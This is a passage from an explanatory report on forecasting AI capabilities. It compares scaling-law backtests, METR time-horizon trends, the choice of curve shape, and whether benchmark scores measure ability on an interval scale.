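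Those are respectable results for curves based on eight models, but they test the forecast over only a small range of compute. PaLM used about 8 times GPT-3's compute, and GPT-4 about 60 times. The forecast's main claim was about models with 1,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute.

### How far ahead the method works

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used a backtest to measure the kind of error that Finnveden had judged by eye. It applied the two-step method to 36 models from 11 architectures, whose compute spanned five orders of magnitude. The benchmarks were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench, a collection of about 200 varied tasks. Epoch AI hid the models with the most scaled compute, fitted an S-curve to the rest, and compared the curve with the hidden scores.

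When extrapolating over one order of magnitude of compute, the predictions for whole benchmarks missed by an average of 6 percentage points, and the error grew gradually over longer extrapolations. The method also needed scores from models that had already begun to improve, because a fit to low scores alone could not locate the steep part of the curve. Extrapolating from all its data, Epoch AI expected models to pass the human level on BIG-Bench, which it put at 80%, at around $6\times10^{25}$ FLOP of scaled compute. It gave a 90% chance that they would do so by $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, about eight times as much.

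Scores on single tasks were harder to predict. More than half of the predictions had errors below 10%, but a minority were off by much more, especially for tasks with multiple-choice scoring. Scores on some tasks jumped abruptly, as arithmetic scores had in Finnveden's data. Averaging across tasks helps because the jumps come at different scales and partly cancel out. These predictions are therefore more useful for forecasting general language ability than for forecasting when a model will manage a particular task.

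How quickly the error grows depends on the test and the models. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, ran a backtest on a task in which the model has to write out an answer instead of choosing one. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and saved copies of each model from different points in its training. The test was 128 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. They skipped the loss and fitted the pass rate directly to compute $C$:

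$$-\log(\text{pass rate}) = E_0 + \frac{C_0}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$E_0$ is the part that more compute never removes, and $C_0$ and $\alpha$ set how fast the rest shrinks. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to predict the performance of the largest model, trained with $2.16\times10^{22}$ FLOP, from models trained with less compute. The predictions and the fitted constants were unstable until the fit included a model within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. The predictions then became reliable, with an error of around 10% of the left-hand side. For a true pass rate of 5%, that means a prediction between 3.7% and 6.7%.

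When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens, the curve fit the models trained with less compute more closely but predicted the largest one no better overall. The fitted constants are also specific to the Pythia training recipe. With a single attempt per problem, $E_0$ was about 2, which implies that these models could not exceed a pass rate of about 14% with any amount of compute. Later models trained differently have exceeded that rate.

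The figure of two orders of magnitude comes from one family of small models on one benchmark, so it is a poor universal limit, but it gives a sense of scale. GPT-4's training compute was within two orders of magnitude of GPT-3's, and Finnveden's near-optimal scores were one to four orders of magnitude beyond that range.

Some researchers have tried to get more information from the known models by no longer using average loss to link the two steps. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict a language model's scores from the model's earlier scores and the probabilities it assigned to 256,000 individual tokens. They used 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted the scores for the rest. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points,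 compared with 3.56 for logistic curves like the one above.

Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves an advantage by supplying the true future loss. A real forecast would have had to predict that loss first, which adds a second source of error. One simplified version of the network received past scores and the average probability of the tokens, and another received only past scores. The version with only past scores did better on eight of the ten main benchmarks, which shows how little the average contributes.

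These gains are for short extrapolations, since going from a fifth of a run to its end multiplies the compute by only five. When Hu and colleagues tested the predictors on model families outside their training data, the logistic curves' error was about four times as large as on families within it. The network did much better, but like the curves, it was given the start of each run it was predicting.

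### What a forecast over time assumes

All of these methods predict a score for a given amount of compute. To predict when a model will reach that score, a forecaster must also estimate when someone will use that much compute, or else fit scores directly to release dates, using time as a proxy for everything that affects them.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted their curves to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Some methods predicted the benchmark score directly. Others first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converted it into a score with an S-curve. One measure was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena,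 a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The other was the first principal component of a model's scores on other benchmarks, which is the single number that best summarises them. The table gives the typical error for the best models of their time, in percentage points, calculated as a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from scaled compute | Starting from release date |
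|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Each group had few leading models, so small differences in the table mean little. But with either intermediate measure, release date was a better predictor than training compute. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. It is a good predictor as long as algorithms keep improving and training runs keep growing at their usual pace.

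Algorithmic progress accounts for a large but uncertain part of that pace. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used more than 200 results on WikiText and the Penn Treebank from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A year of progress at that rate is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.8, with an interval of 1.5 to 64.

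Suppose training compute also doubles every nine months, a rate that Pimpale and colleagues cite for large models. Together, the two trends multiply effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by seven each year. The slope of a graph of scores against dates reflects that sevenfold increase. If spending froze and chips stopped getting cheaper while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at about 53% of its old speed. Using the ends of the interval instead of the central estimate gives a range of 29% to 82%.

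That calculation treats the two trends as independent, but they may not be, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which take compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this dependence in a forecast of models' time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it can complete with a given success rate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures it mainly on software tasks. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months.

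Their model has two equations. The horizon $Y$ depends on effective compute, which is training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms $A$. The algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experimental compute $E$ and on how far they have come already:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. It stays constant only if the top and the bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, so algorithms end up growing at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate $g$, the horizon grows at

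$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g,$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. Since the horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues inferred that $\gamma$ was constant too. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the horizon, because it slows the algorithms as well. A freeze in compute would eventually stop progress altogether, where the earlier calculation had it continuing at half speed.

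To check the constant $\gamma$, they looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes built with nearly the same algorithms. Over about four orders of magnitude in compute, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line on logarithmic axes, with some levelling off at the top. They called this consistent with the theory but not decisive.

They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. If the trend simply continued, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2029; with the slowdown, they would reach it in 2033. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings they need happen after the slowdown begins. For example, six doublings take three and a half years at seven months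 each, but seven years at fourteen months each.

The forecast assumes that compute limits algorithmic research. Whitfill and colleagues point out that this assumption rules out the possibility that AI systems do so much of the research that algorithmic progress speeds up without extra compute. The forecast also depends on past growth having been steady, and the seven-month doubling time already looks too long for recent years. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a later correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.

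### Compute spent after pretraining

Forecasts from compute usually count only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have also used large amounts of compute for reasoning training, which rewards a model for solving problems with checkable answers. The model learns to write out long chains of working before it replies, and this increases inference compute, the compute used to run a trained model. The $6ND$ in the first step includes neither reasoning training nor inference compute.

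Repeated attempts can raise scores substantially even without reasoning training. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, a problem counted as solved if any of $k$ attempts was right. A model with an independent 5% chance on each attempt would solve a problem 99% of the time in 100 attempts, with no change to its pretraining. Using this in practice requires some way to recognise the right answer. More attempts also raised the scaling law's exponent $\alpha$, from 0.12 at one attempt to 0.375 at 10,000, so performance improved more steeply with training compute.

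The software around a model also affects its score. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set of tools. The best public system known to use the same model scored 62.2%. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best available. They warned that both might be too low because they left out growth in inference compute.

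Loss on ordinary text predicts benchmark scores poorly when models differ in their training after pretraining. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The models came from six families and had undergone six kinds of later training. The rank correlation between loss on web text and benchmark score was 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match in order and 0 no relation.

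Patel and colleagues did much better by showing each model a worked solution and recording how well it predicted the solution's tokens. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give the crucial steps a high probability when it sees what came before them. From these records they computed 80 measures, such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's top five choices. A weighted combination of these measures reached a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks they had held back. In a separate test on training runs, similar measures roughly halved the error of forecasts over an 18-fold increase in compute. The ranking method requires worked solutions for the target benchmark, and known scores on other benchmarks to set the weights.

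## Choosing the shape of the curve

After collecting scores and compute figures, a forecaster has to decide what kind of curve to fit to them. Finnveden fitted straight lines and S-curves to the scores of the same eight models and expected each to be wrong in a different way. The choice makes little difference close to the data, but far beyond them it can affect the forecast more than the data do.

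### Five shapes and what would produce them

In these formulas, $y$ is the quantity to forecast and $x$ is usually a date or the logarithm of training compute, except in the power law, where $x$ is compute itself. The other letters are constants that the forecaster knows or estimates from the data.

| Shape | Formula |
|---|---|
| Line | $y = a + bx$ |
| Exponential | $y = a\,e^{bx}$ |
| Power law | $y = a + bx^{-c}$ |
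| Logistic | $y = \dfrac{M}{1+e^{-k(x-x_0)}}$ |
| Piecewise line | $y = a + bx$ up to $x = d$, and a different slope after it |

On a line, every step along $x$ adds the same amount. Test results would follow a line if the questions ranged evenly from easy to hard and each tenfold increase in compute let models answer the next batch.

On an exponential, every step multiplies $y$ by the same factor, so something that doubles every seven months is growing exponentially. This happens when the amount added is proportional to the amount already there. Early in an epidemic, for example, twice as many patients means twice as many new infections. An exponential becomes a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic.

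A power law describes diminishing returns, where each tenfold increase in $x$ removes the same fraction of what remains above the floor $a$. A learner would behave this way if it picked up common patterns first and had to read more and more text to find the rare ones. Loss usually falls along a curve like this.

A logistic curve starts out almost exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling $M$. Its slope is $ky(1 - y/M)$, so growth depends on both the current level $y$ and how far it is from the ceiling. An epidemic, for example, slows once few people remain to infect. Benchmark scores can follow the same curve if most questions are of medium difficulty and a few are very easy or very hard. A benchmark's ceiling is roughly known, because no model can score above 100%, though errors in the answer key may lower the limit slightly. For quantities with no obvious maximum, the forecaster has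 to estimate $M$ along with the curve's other parameters.

A piecewise curve fits when the process changes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on S-curves in AI forecasting, gives the airspeed record as an example. Engineers improved propeller planes until the planes approached their limits, then turbojets took over, and then ramjets. Each kind of engine had its own S-curve, so the record climbed in stages.

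### Three scores, six forecasts

Suppose three models score 10%, 20% and 30% at $10^{22}$, $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, on a scale where guessing scores 0. All six curves in the table pass through the first and last scores but differ between and beyond them.

| Curve | Score at $10^{23}$ | Score at $10^{25}$ | FLOP needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 20.0 | 40.0 | $10^{30}$ |
| Exponential | 17.3 | 52.0 | $10^{26}$ |
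| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 17.9 | 45.7 | $10^{28.5}$ |
| Logistic, ceiling 60% | 18.5 | 41.5 | never |
| Logistic, ceiling estimated from the scores | 20.0 | 36.0 | never |
| Power law in the share of wrong answers | 20.6 | 38.3 | $10^{39.5}$ |

Every curve comes within 3 points of the middle score, and the logistics with ceilings of 100% and 60% come within about 2. Yet their estimates of the compute needed to reach 90% range from a hundred times the last model's to an amount nobody could ever supply. The exponential can't hold indefinitely, because it passes 100% soon after $10^{26}$ FLOP. One more model at $10^{25}$ FLOP might show that the exponential is wrong, but it would do little to distinguish between the other five curves, which all predict scores between 36% and 46% at that compute.

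If scores follow the logistic that levels off at 100%, the line overestimates the compute needed to reach 90% by a factor of about 30. But it underestimates the compute needed to reach 99%, giving about $10^{31}$ FLOP instead of about $10^{32}$. If the true ceiling is 60%, the line predicts scores that no model will reach.

The fifth row shows that early scores are a poor guide to a ceiling. A logistic with an unknown ceiling has three constants, so it can pass exactly through three points. The curve through these three levels off at 40%. If the middle model had scored 18% instead of 20%, the ceiling would have been 90%. On a test of 400 questions, chance alone moves a score of 20% by about 2 points.

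### Four shapes through METR's data

Real series have more than three points, but a large dataset can leave the same ambiguity. METR's time horizons are the best-documented case. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they do not measure language ability. The data are good, however, because the series goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and has no maximum score, and METR has published the results of individual attempts.

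A statistical reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, treats METR's tasks like questions in an exam. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, and each task $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a number $a_j$ for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a skilled human needs. It also includes a random amount, because two one-hour tasks can differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each constant instead of a single best one.

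The reanalysis then fitted four curves to ability over time: linear, quadratic, power law and saturating. Because ability tracks the logarithm of task length, the linear curve means that the horizon grows exponentially, doubling about every 4.3 months. The quadratic curve speeds up, the power law can speed up or slow down, and the saturating curve is an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fit the past about equally well. The table shows when models would reach a 50% success rate on tasks of two lengths under each curve. The longer length, 125 years of human work, comes from a forecast by the AI Futures group of when AI could automate coding.

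| Shape of ability over time | One month, mean date | 125 years, mean date | 125 years, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | – |

The linear and quadratic versions differ by 10 months on the first milestone and by 31 months on the second. Each interval assumes that its curve has the correct shape, so none includes the uncertainty about the shape. The intervals are also too narrow because, as the reanalysis acknowledges, it treats the human times as exact.

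A METR researcher replied that the main analysis had left out models from before 2024, and guessed that the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The author then refitted all four shapes to the full data. They still fit almost equally well, although all of them fit poorly around a visible kink where the newer data begin.

The replies also disputed a second claim, that METR's horizons at 80% success were about ten times too long. A model might manage 80% on tasks of average difficulty for their length but do much worse on a random task of that length, because the hard tasks lower its success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis put the 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for random tasks. METR had reported about 15 minutes, which the author took to be an average-difficulty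 horizon. The METR researcher answered that METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, which brings its figure closer to the random-task horizon. The author conceded that METR's figure was not an average-difficulty horizon, but doubted that it was a random-task horizon either.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, built his own Bayesian version using the second definition. His 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis treated errors in the human times as differences in difficulty, because many of those times were only estimates. By his count, people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks.

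The choice of shape affects forecasts more than this argument does. In the reanalysis, switching from the first definition to the second delays the forecast date for a 125-year horizon at 80% success by 10 to 20 months. Switching from a quadratic curve to a linear one delays it by 34 months under the first definition and 44 months under the second.

Another argument for acceleration does not depend on the fit. METR (2026) points out that a truly general AI could do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential never becomes infinite, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. There is little data on when this would happen or how sharply, and METR notes that the AI Futures forecast depends heavily on both.

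### Curves that can bend

A forecaster who suspects that a trend has changed can fit a curve with a bend in it. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that follows one power law and then moves smoothly to another. With a single break it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-cf},$$

where $y$ is a loss or an error rate and $x$ is the amount of compute, data or parameters. Well below the break at $d$, the large bracket is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent $c_0$. Well above $d$, the bracket shrinks like $(x/d)^{-c}$, so the exponent becomes $c_0 + c$. The constant $f$ sets how gradual the change is. Each further break multiplies the formula by another bracket and adds three more constants.

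A broken law is more flexible than a logistic because its two ends can vary independently. The steepness of a logistic near the bottom determines how quickly it levels off near the top, so scores from weak models affect the forecast for strong ones.

Caballero and colleagues tested the broken law against four simpler formulas by hiding the points with the most training data and predicting them from the rest. On 20 language tasks, including translation and items from BIG-Bench, the broken law made the best prediction for 15, and the next best formulas were best for two each. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that the broken law, given enough breaks, can fit any smooth curve, so these held-out predictions are the evidence that matters.

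They also found where the method stops working. They trained small models to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of different sizes, and averaged the error over a thousand runs at each size. The error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. The broken law predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included models trained on at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, it needed points up to 415, almost exactly where the bend lies. So a broken law can describe a bend that has already begun, but it can't predict a sharp bend that is still some way ahead, because the earlier data contain no sign of it.

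Estimating the additional constants also requires data. Caballero and colleagues tried the formula on GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions, the same eight models Finnveden used. On some tasks, the scores of the seven smaller models were enough to predict the largest model's score. On many others, the scores were too noisy, and the fit would have needed considerably more models.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared the broken law with something much simpler. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted accuracy $Q$ directly to compute $C$:

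$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

This is the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used for pass rates, without their term for problems that more compute never solves. It has two constants, compared with six for a broken law with one break, but still gives an S-shaped curve when accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted both formulas to models trained with up to $6\times10^{21}$ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. Over twelve benchmarks, the simple law was off by 2.0 percentage points on average and the broken law by 2.5. Each was more accurate on six benchmarks, so neither has a clear advantage at this range. In a second comparison, the more flexible broken law fitted the known models more closely, with a typical error of 0.7 points against 1.1, but predicted the larger models less accurately, with an error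 of 2.0 points against 1.5. The two-step method was off by more than 4 points, because errors in predicting the loss carried over into the scores.

Choosing a simple curve still leaves the long-range forecast uncertain. The formula of Krajewski and colleagues, drawn through the first and last scores of the three-point example, reaches 90% at about $10^{31.5}$ FLOP. That is a thousand times the compute at which the logistic reaches 90%, even though both are S-curves that end at 100%.

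### The change of pace in 2024

The most important recent bend is in measures of general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* follows the highest score to date from December 2021 to December 2025. Two lines that meet in April 2024 fit the 17 record-setting models better than a single line does. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it, an increase that Epoch AI rounds to 90%.

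Two joined lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used two standard measures of fit that penalise additional constants. The joined lines scored better on both. Across 2,000 random resamplings of the records, they scored better 90% of the time on one measure and about 80% on the other. The size and date of the change are much less certain, with 90% intervals running from a 1.3-fold to a 3.1-fold speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024.

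Extending the old line from April 2024 would have produced a forecast about 12 points too low by the end of 2025. That error is close to the gap of about 13 points on the index between GPT-4o and o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released eight months after GPT-4o.

The sharp corner in April 2024 comes partly from the method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, the Epoch AI paper behind the index, uses a single break as a deliberate simplification, and progress may have sped up gradually. The first analysis did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried eight shapes on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems. The shapes ranged from a single line to a hyperbola, $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$, which becomes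 infinite at the date $t_0$.

Epoch AI fitted each shape to the early data, predicted what came next, added one more observation and repeated. On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. None of the eight shapes had a ceiling, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether progress will level off.

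On WeirdML, a single line predicted best, with no sign of a speed-up. Epoch AI suggested that this was because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reasoning training because a computer can check the answers. Translation, conversation and summarising are harder to check, so a forecast of language ability should not assume that progress on them also sped up by 90%.

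Reasoning models do not neatly explain the timing either. A LessWrong discussion, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, notes that METR's faster trend seems to start in February or March 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, that September, and several models without reasoning training already lie on the faster line. Epoch AI dated the bend in METR's data to October 2024. Korenblit, a data science student who extended the Bayesian reanalysis, also dated it to early 2024. When he combined a bent curve with a straight one, the bent curve received 64% of the weight, which he called "a lean, not a clear win". Even in hindsight, analysts of the same data disagree by more than half a year about when the trend changed.

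### How to choose

Straight lines predict better than their reputation suggests. A line has only two constants, so it has little freedom to fit noise. Of Epoch AI's eight shapes, either a single line or a pair of lines made the best predictions on each of the four measures. This depended on using suitable axes. METR's horizon was on a logarithmic scale, and a line through the raw horizons in minutes would have predicted very badly.

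Backtesting a line along with every rival shape shows whether the line is good enough. The distance between the known and the hidden data should be as long as the forecast, but usually it can't be. Epoch AI judged its curves mainly at six months, and Krajewski and colleagues tested theirs over less than a tenfold increase in compute. Success at those distances is weak evidence about the next five years or the next thousandfold increase in compute.

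When several shapes pass such a test, a forecaster should report all of them. Most methods for extending scaling curves return a single best-fitting curve, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes. This hides the disagreement between shapes, and so does averaging the dates they predict. Someone who gives the saturating curve in the METR reanalysis a 20% chance of being right should report about a 20% chance that models will never reach a 125-year horizon, and an average date leaves that out.

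A forecast with a ceiling also needs a reason for the ceiling, because the data rarely provide one. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its turning point was far in the future. The paper measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR's main trend uses the horizon's logarithm. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last of the 15 models, had a horizon of about 160 minutes, and GPT-4 had one of about 5. In the paper's fit, a 10% error on the newer model, about 16 minutes, therefore counts for more than an error as large as GPT-4's entire horizon, so the last few models largely determine the curve.

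According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model did not follow the forecast. The essay groups that forecast with United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to level off, and with years of official forecasts that solar power growth was about to stall. In each case there probably was a limit, but the forecasters expected it too soon.

Ge and colleagues did offer a mechanism as well. They modelled the horizon as a product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning:

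$$h = \gamma_1\, B(t)\,\bigl(1+\gamma_2\, R(t)\bigr)$$

$B$ and $R$ each rise along a logistic curve, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much they contribute. If $R$ rises as $B$ flattens, their product can look exponential for years and then stop growing once both level off. The fit put the steepest point for the underlying models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the failure of the single S-curve doesn't refute the two-curve model. The forecast of a plateau assumes that no third technique will do what reasoning did. Ge and colleagues left that question to others, called continued exponential growth plausible, and said that the data alone could not rule out either outcome.

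For people who have no such model, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a trend should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. In its usual mathematical form, a trend that has lasted $T$ years has a $T/(T+t)$ chance of lasting another $t$ years. The essay counts seven years of rapid AI progress since 2019, which gives a 22% chance of that progress ending within the next two. But the rule should be applied from the last change in the trend's shape, which Epoch AI's evidence puts at about April 2024. The current trend is therefore about two years old and has a 50% chance of changing again within two years, by either slowing down or speeding up further.

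## Whether equal steps in score are equal steps in ability

A trend that looks straight on one scale can curve on another, so part of the argument over the trend's shape is about the scale. The first premise of the straight-line argument is that equal steps in score are equal steps in ability, and whether that is true depends on what kind of scale the score is.

### Three kinds of scale

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal. The runner in second place beat the runner in third, but the gap could have been a tenth of a second or a minute. Relabelling positions 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 10 and 500 would lose no information, because the order would stay the same.

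On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences in number mean equal differences in the thing measured. Warming from 20 to 30 degrees is half the increase from 100 to 120, and it is still half in Fahrenheit, where the increases are 18 and 36 degrees. Only changes to the zero and the size of the unit, $y = mx + c$, preserve such comparisons. Because the zero is arbitrary, ratios of the readings themselves aren't meaningful, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

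A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length and time do. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is half as fast as someone who takes 10.

"Linear", "accelerating" and "slowing down" all compare the sizes of steps, so they are meaningful only on a scale that is at least interval. A benchmark score is a ratio scale of questions answered correctly, since 20 right answers are twice as many as 10. But a forecaster who reads it as a scale of ability can go wrong, because equal steps in score may not be equal steps in ability.

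### One record on four scales

Suppose the best model on some test gets 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% of the answers right in four successive years. The odds in the table are the number of right answers for each wrong one. The last column shows how long it would take to go from 95% to 99% if the latest yearly change repeated every year.

| Scale | Four years | Yearly change | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
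| Accuracy | 60, 80, 90, 95% | +20, +10, +5 points | 0.8 |
| Error rate | 40, 20, 10, 5% | halves each time | 2.3 |
| Odds of a right answer | 1.5, 4, 9, 19 | +2.5, +5, +10 | 8.0 |
| Logarithm of the odds | 0.41, 1.39, 2.20, 2.94 | +0.98, +0.81, +0.75 | 2.2 |

Accuracy is rising more slowly each year, the error rate is falling steadily by half each year, and the odds of a correct answer are rising faster each year. The logarithm of the odds is rising slightly more slowly each year. All four measures are valid, and each is useful to someone. A customer who pays per correct answer cares about accuracy. An editor who corrects the mistakes cares about the error rate, because each year there are half as many to correct. Someone who leaves the model running until its first mistake cares about the odds, because they equal the average number of correct answers before that mistake if errors are independent.

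Changing the scale doesn't by itself change the forecast. If the error rate halves again, accuracy will be 97.5% and the odds will be 39, whichever one a forecaster plots. The dates in the last column differ because each row assumes that progress is steady in a different way.

### The missing y-axis

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the fullest case against reading ability off such graphs. Lewis claims that no existing measure puts AI ability on an interval scale, so nobody can tell from a graph whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall".

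The argument depends on two links. The first is between a measurement and the thing measured, such as a mark on a maths test and skill at answering maths questions. The second is between the thing measured and what people care about, such as being good at maths. Loose links are enough to support a claim about order. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. But hardly anyone would conclude that the first pupil is 50% better at maths, because a claim about size needs both links to be nearly exact.

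A score can have equal units and still not measure ability in equal steps. The number of words someone knows is a ratio scale, but a learner who goes from 2,000 words to 3,000 improves much more at the language than one who goes from 30,000 to 31,000. Lewis thinks loss has the same weakness. Bits are exact units of surprise, but removing a tenth of a bit may not always add the same amount of ability.

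The size of a step on a benchmark also depends on which questions its makers happened to include. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a related essay, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 very hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved. The score would rise by the same amount whether the model had become better at mathematics in general or had learned one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems.

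Even the ranking of two models can be unclear. According to the same essay, one of two Gemini 3 models from Google solved about 40% of FrontierMath's ordinary problems and 20% of its hardest tier, while the other solved 60% of the ordinary problems and 5% of the hardest tier. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest tier gets.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index sets its steps

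The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to get around the quirks of single tests by combining dozens of them. It uses the same formula as the reanalysis of METR's data, but counts a whole benchmark as one item. For a model with capability $C_m$ and a benchmark with difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$,

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

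The formula can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the easier one, model A scores 27% and model B scores 73%, which puts B 2 units above A. On the harder one, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%, which puts C 2 units above B. C is therefore 4 units above A, and the formula predicts that C would score 95% on the easier benchmark. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the fit has to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match all the scores. In its original paper, Epoch AI estimated 253 constants from 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks.

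The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. The paper used one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to fix both. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 is therefore 15% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published scale, but it was 35% or 46% above on the paper's scale, depending on the version of Claude. These percentages depend on where the zero is placed, so they don't measure how much more capable GPT-5 is.

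Differences in capability are supposed to be more meaningful than differences in score, but their relative size depends on the logistic curve the forecaster assumed. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is one unit of capability, and so is going from 88% to 95%. For yearly scores of 60, 80, 90 and 95%, the logistic curve makes the last year's gain about three quarters of the first year's, whereas a straight line clipped at 0% and 100% makes it a quarter.

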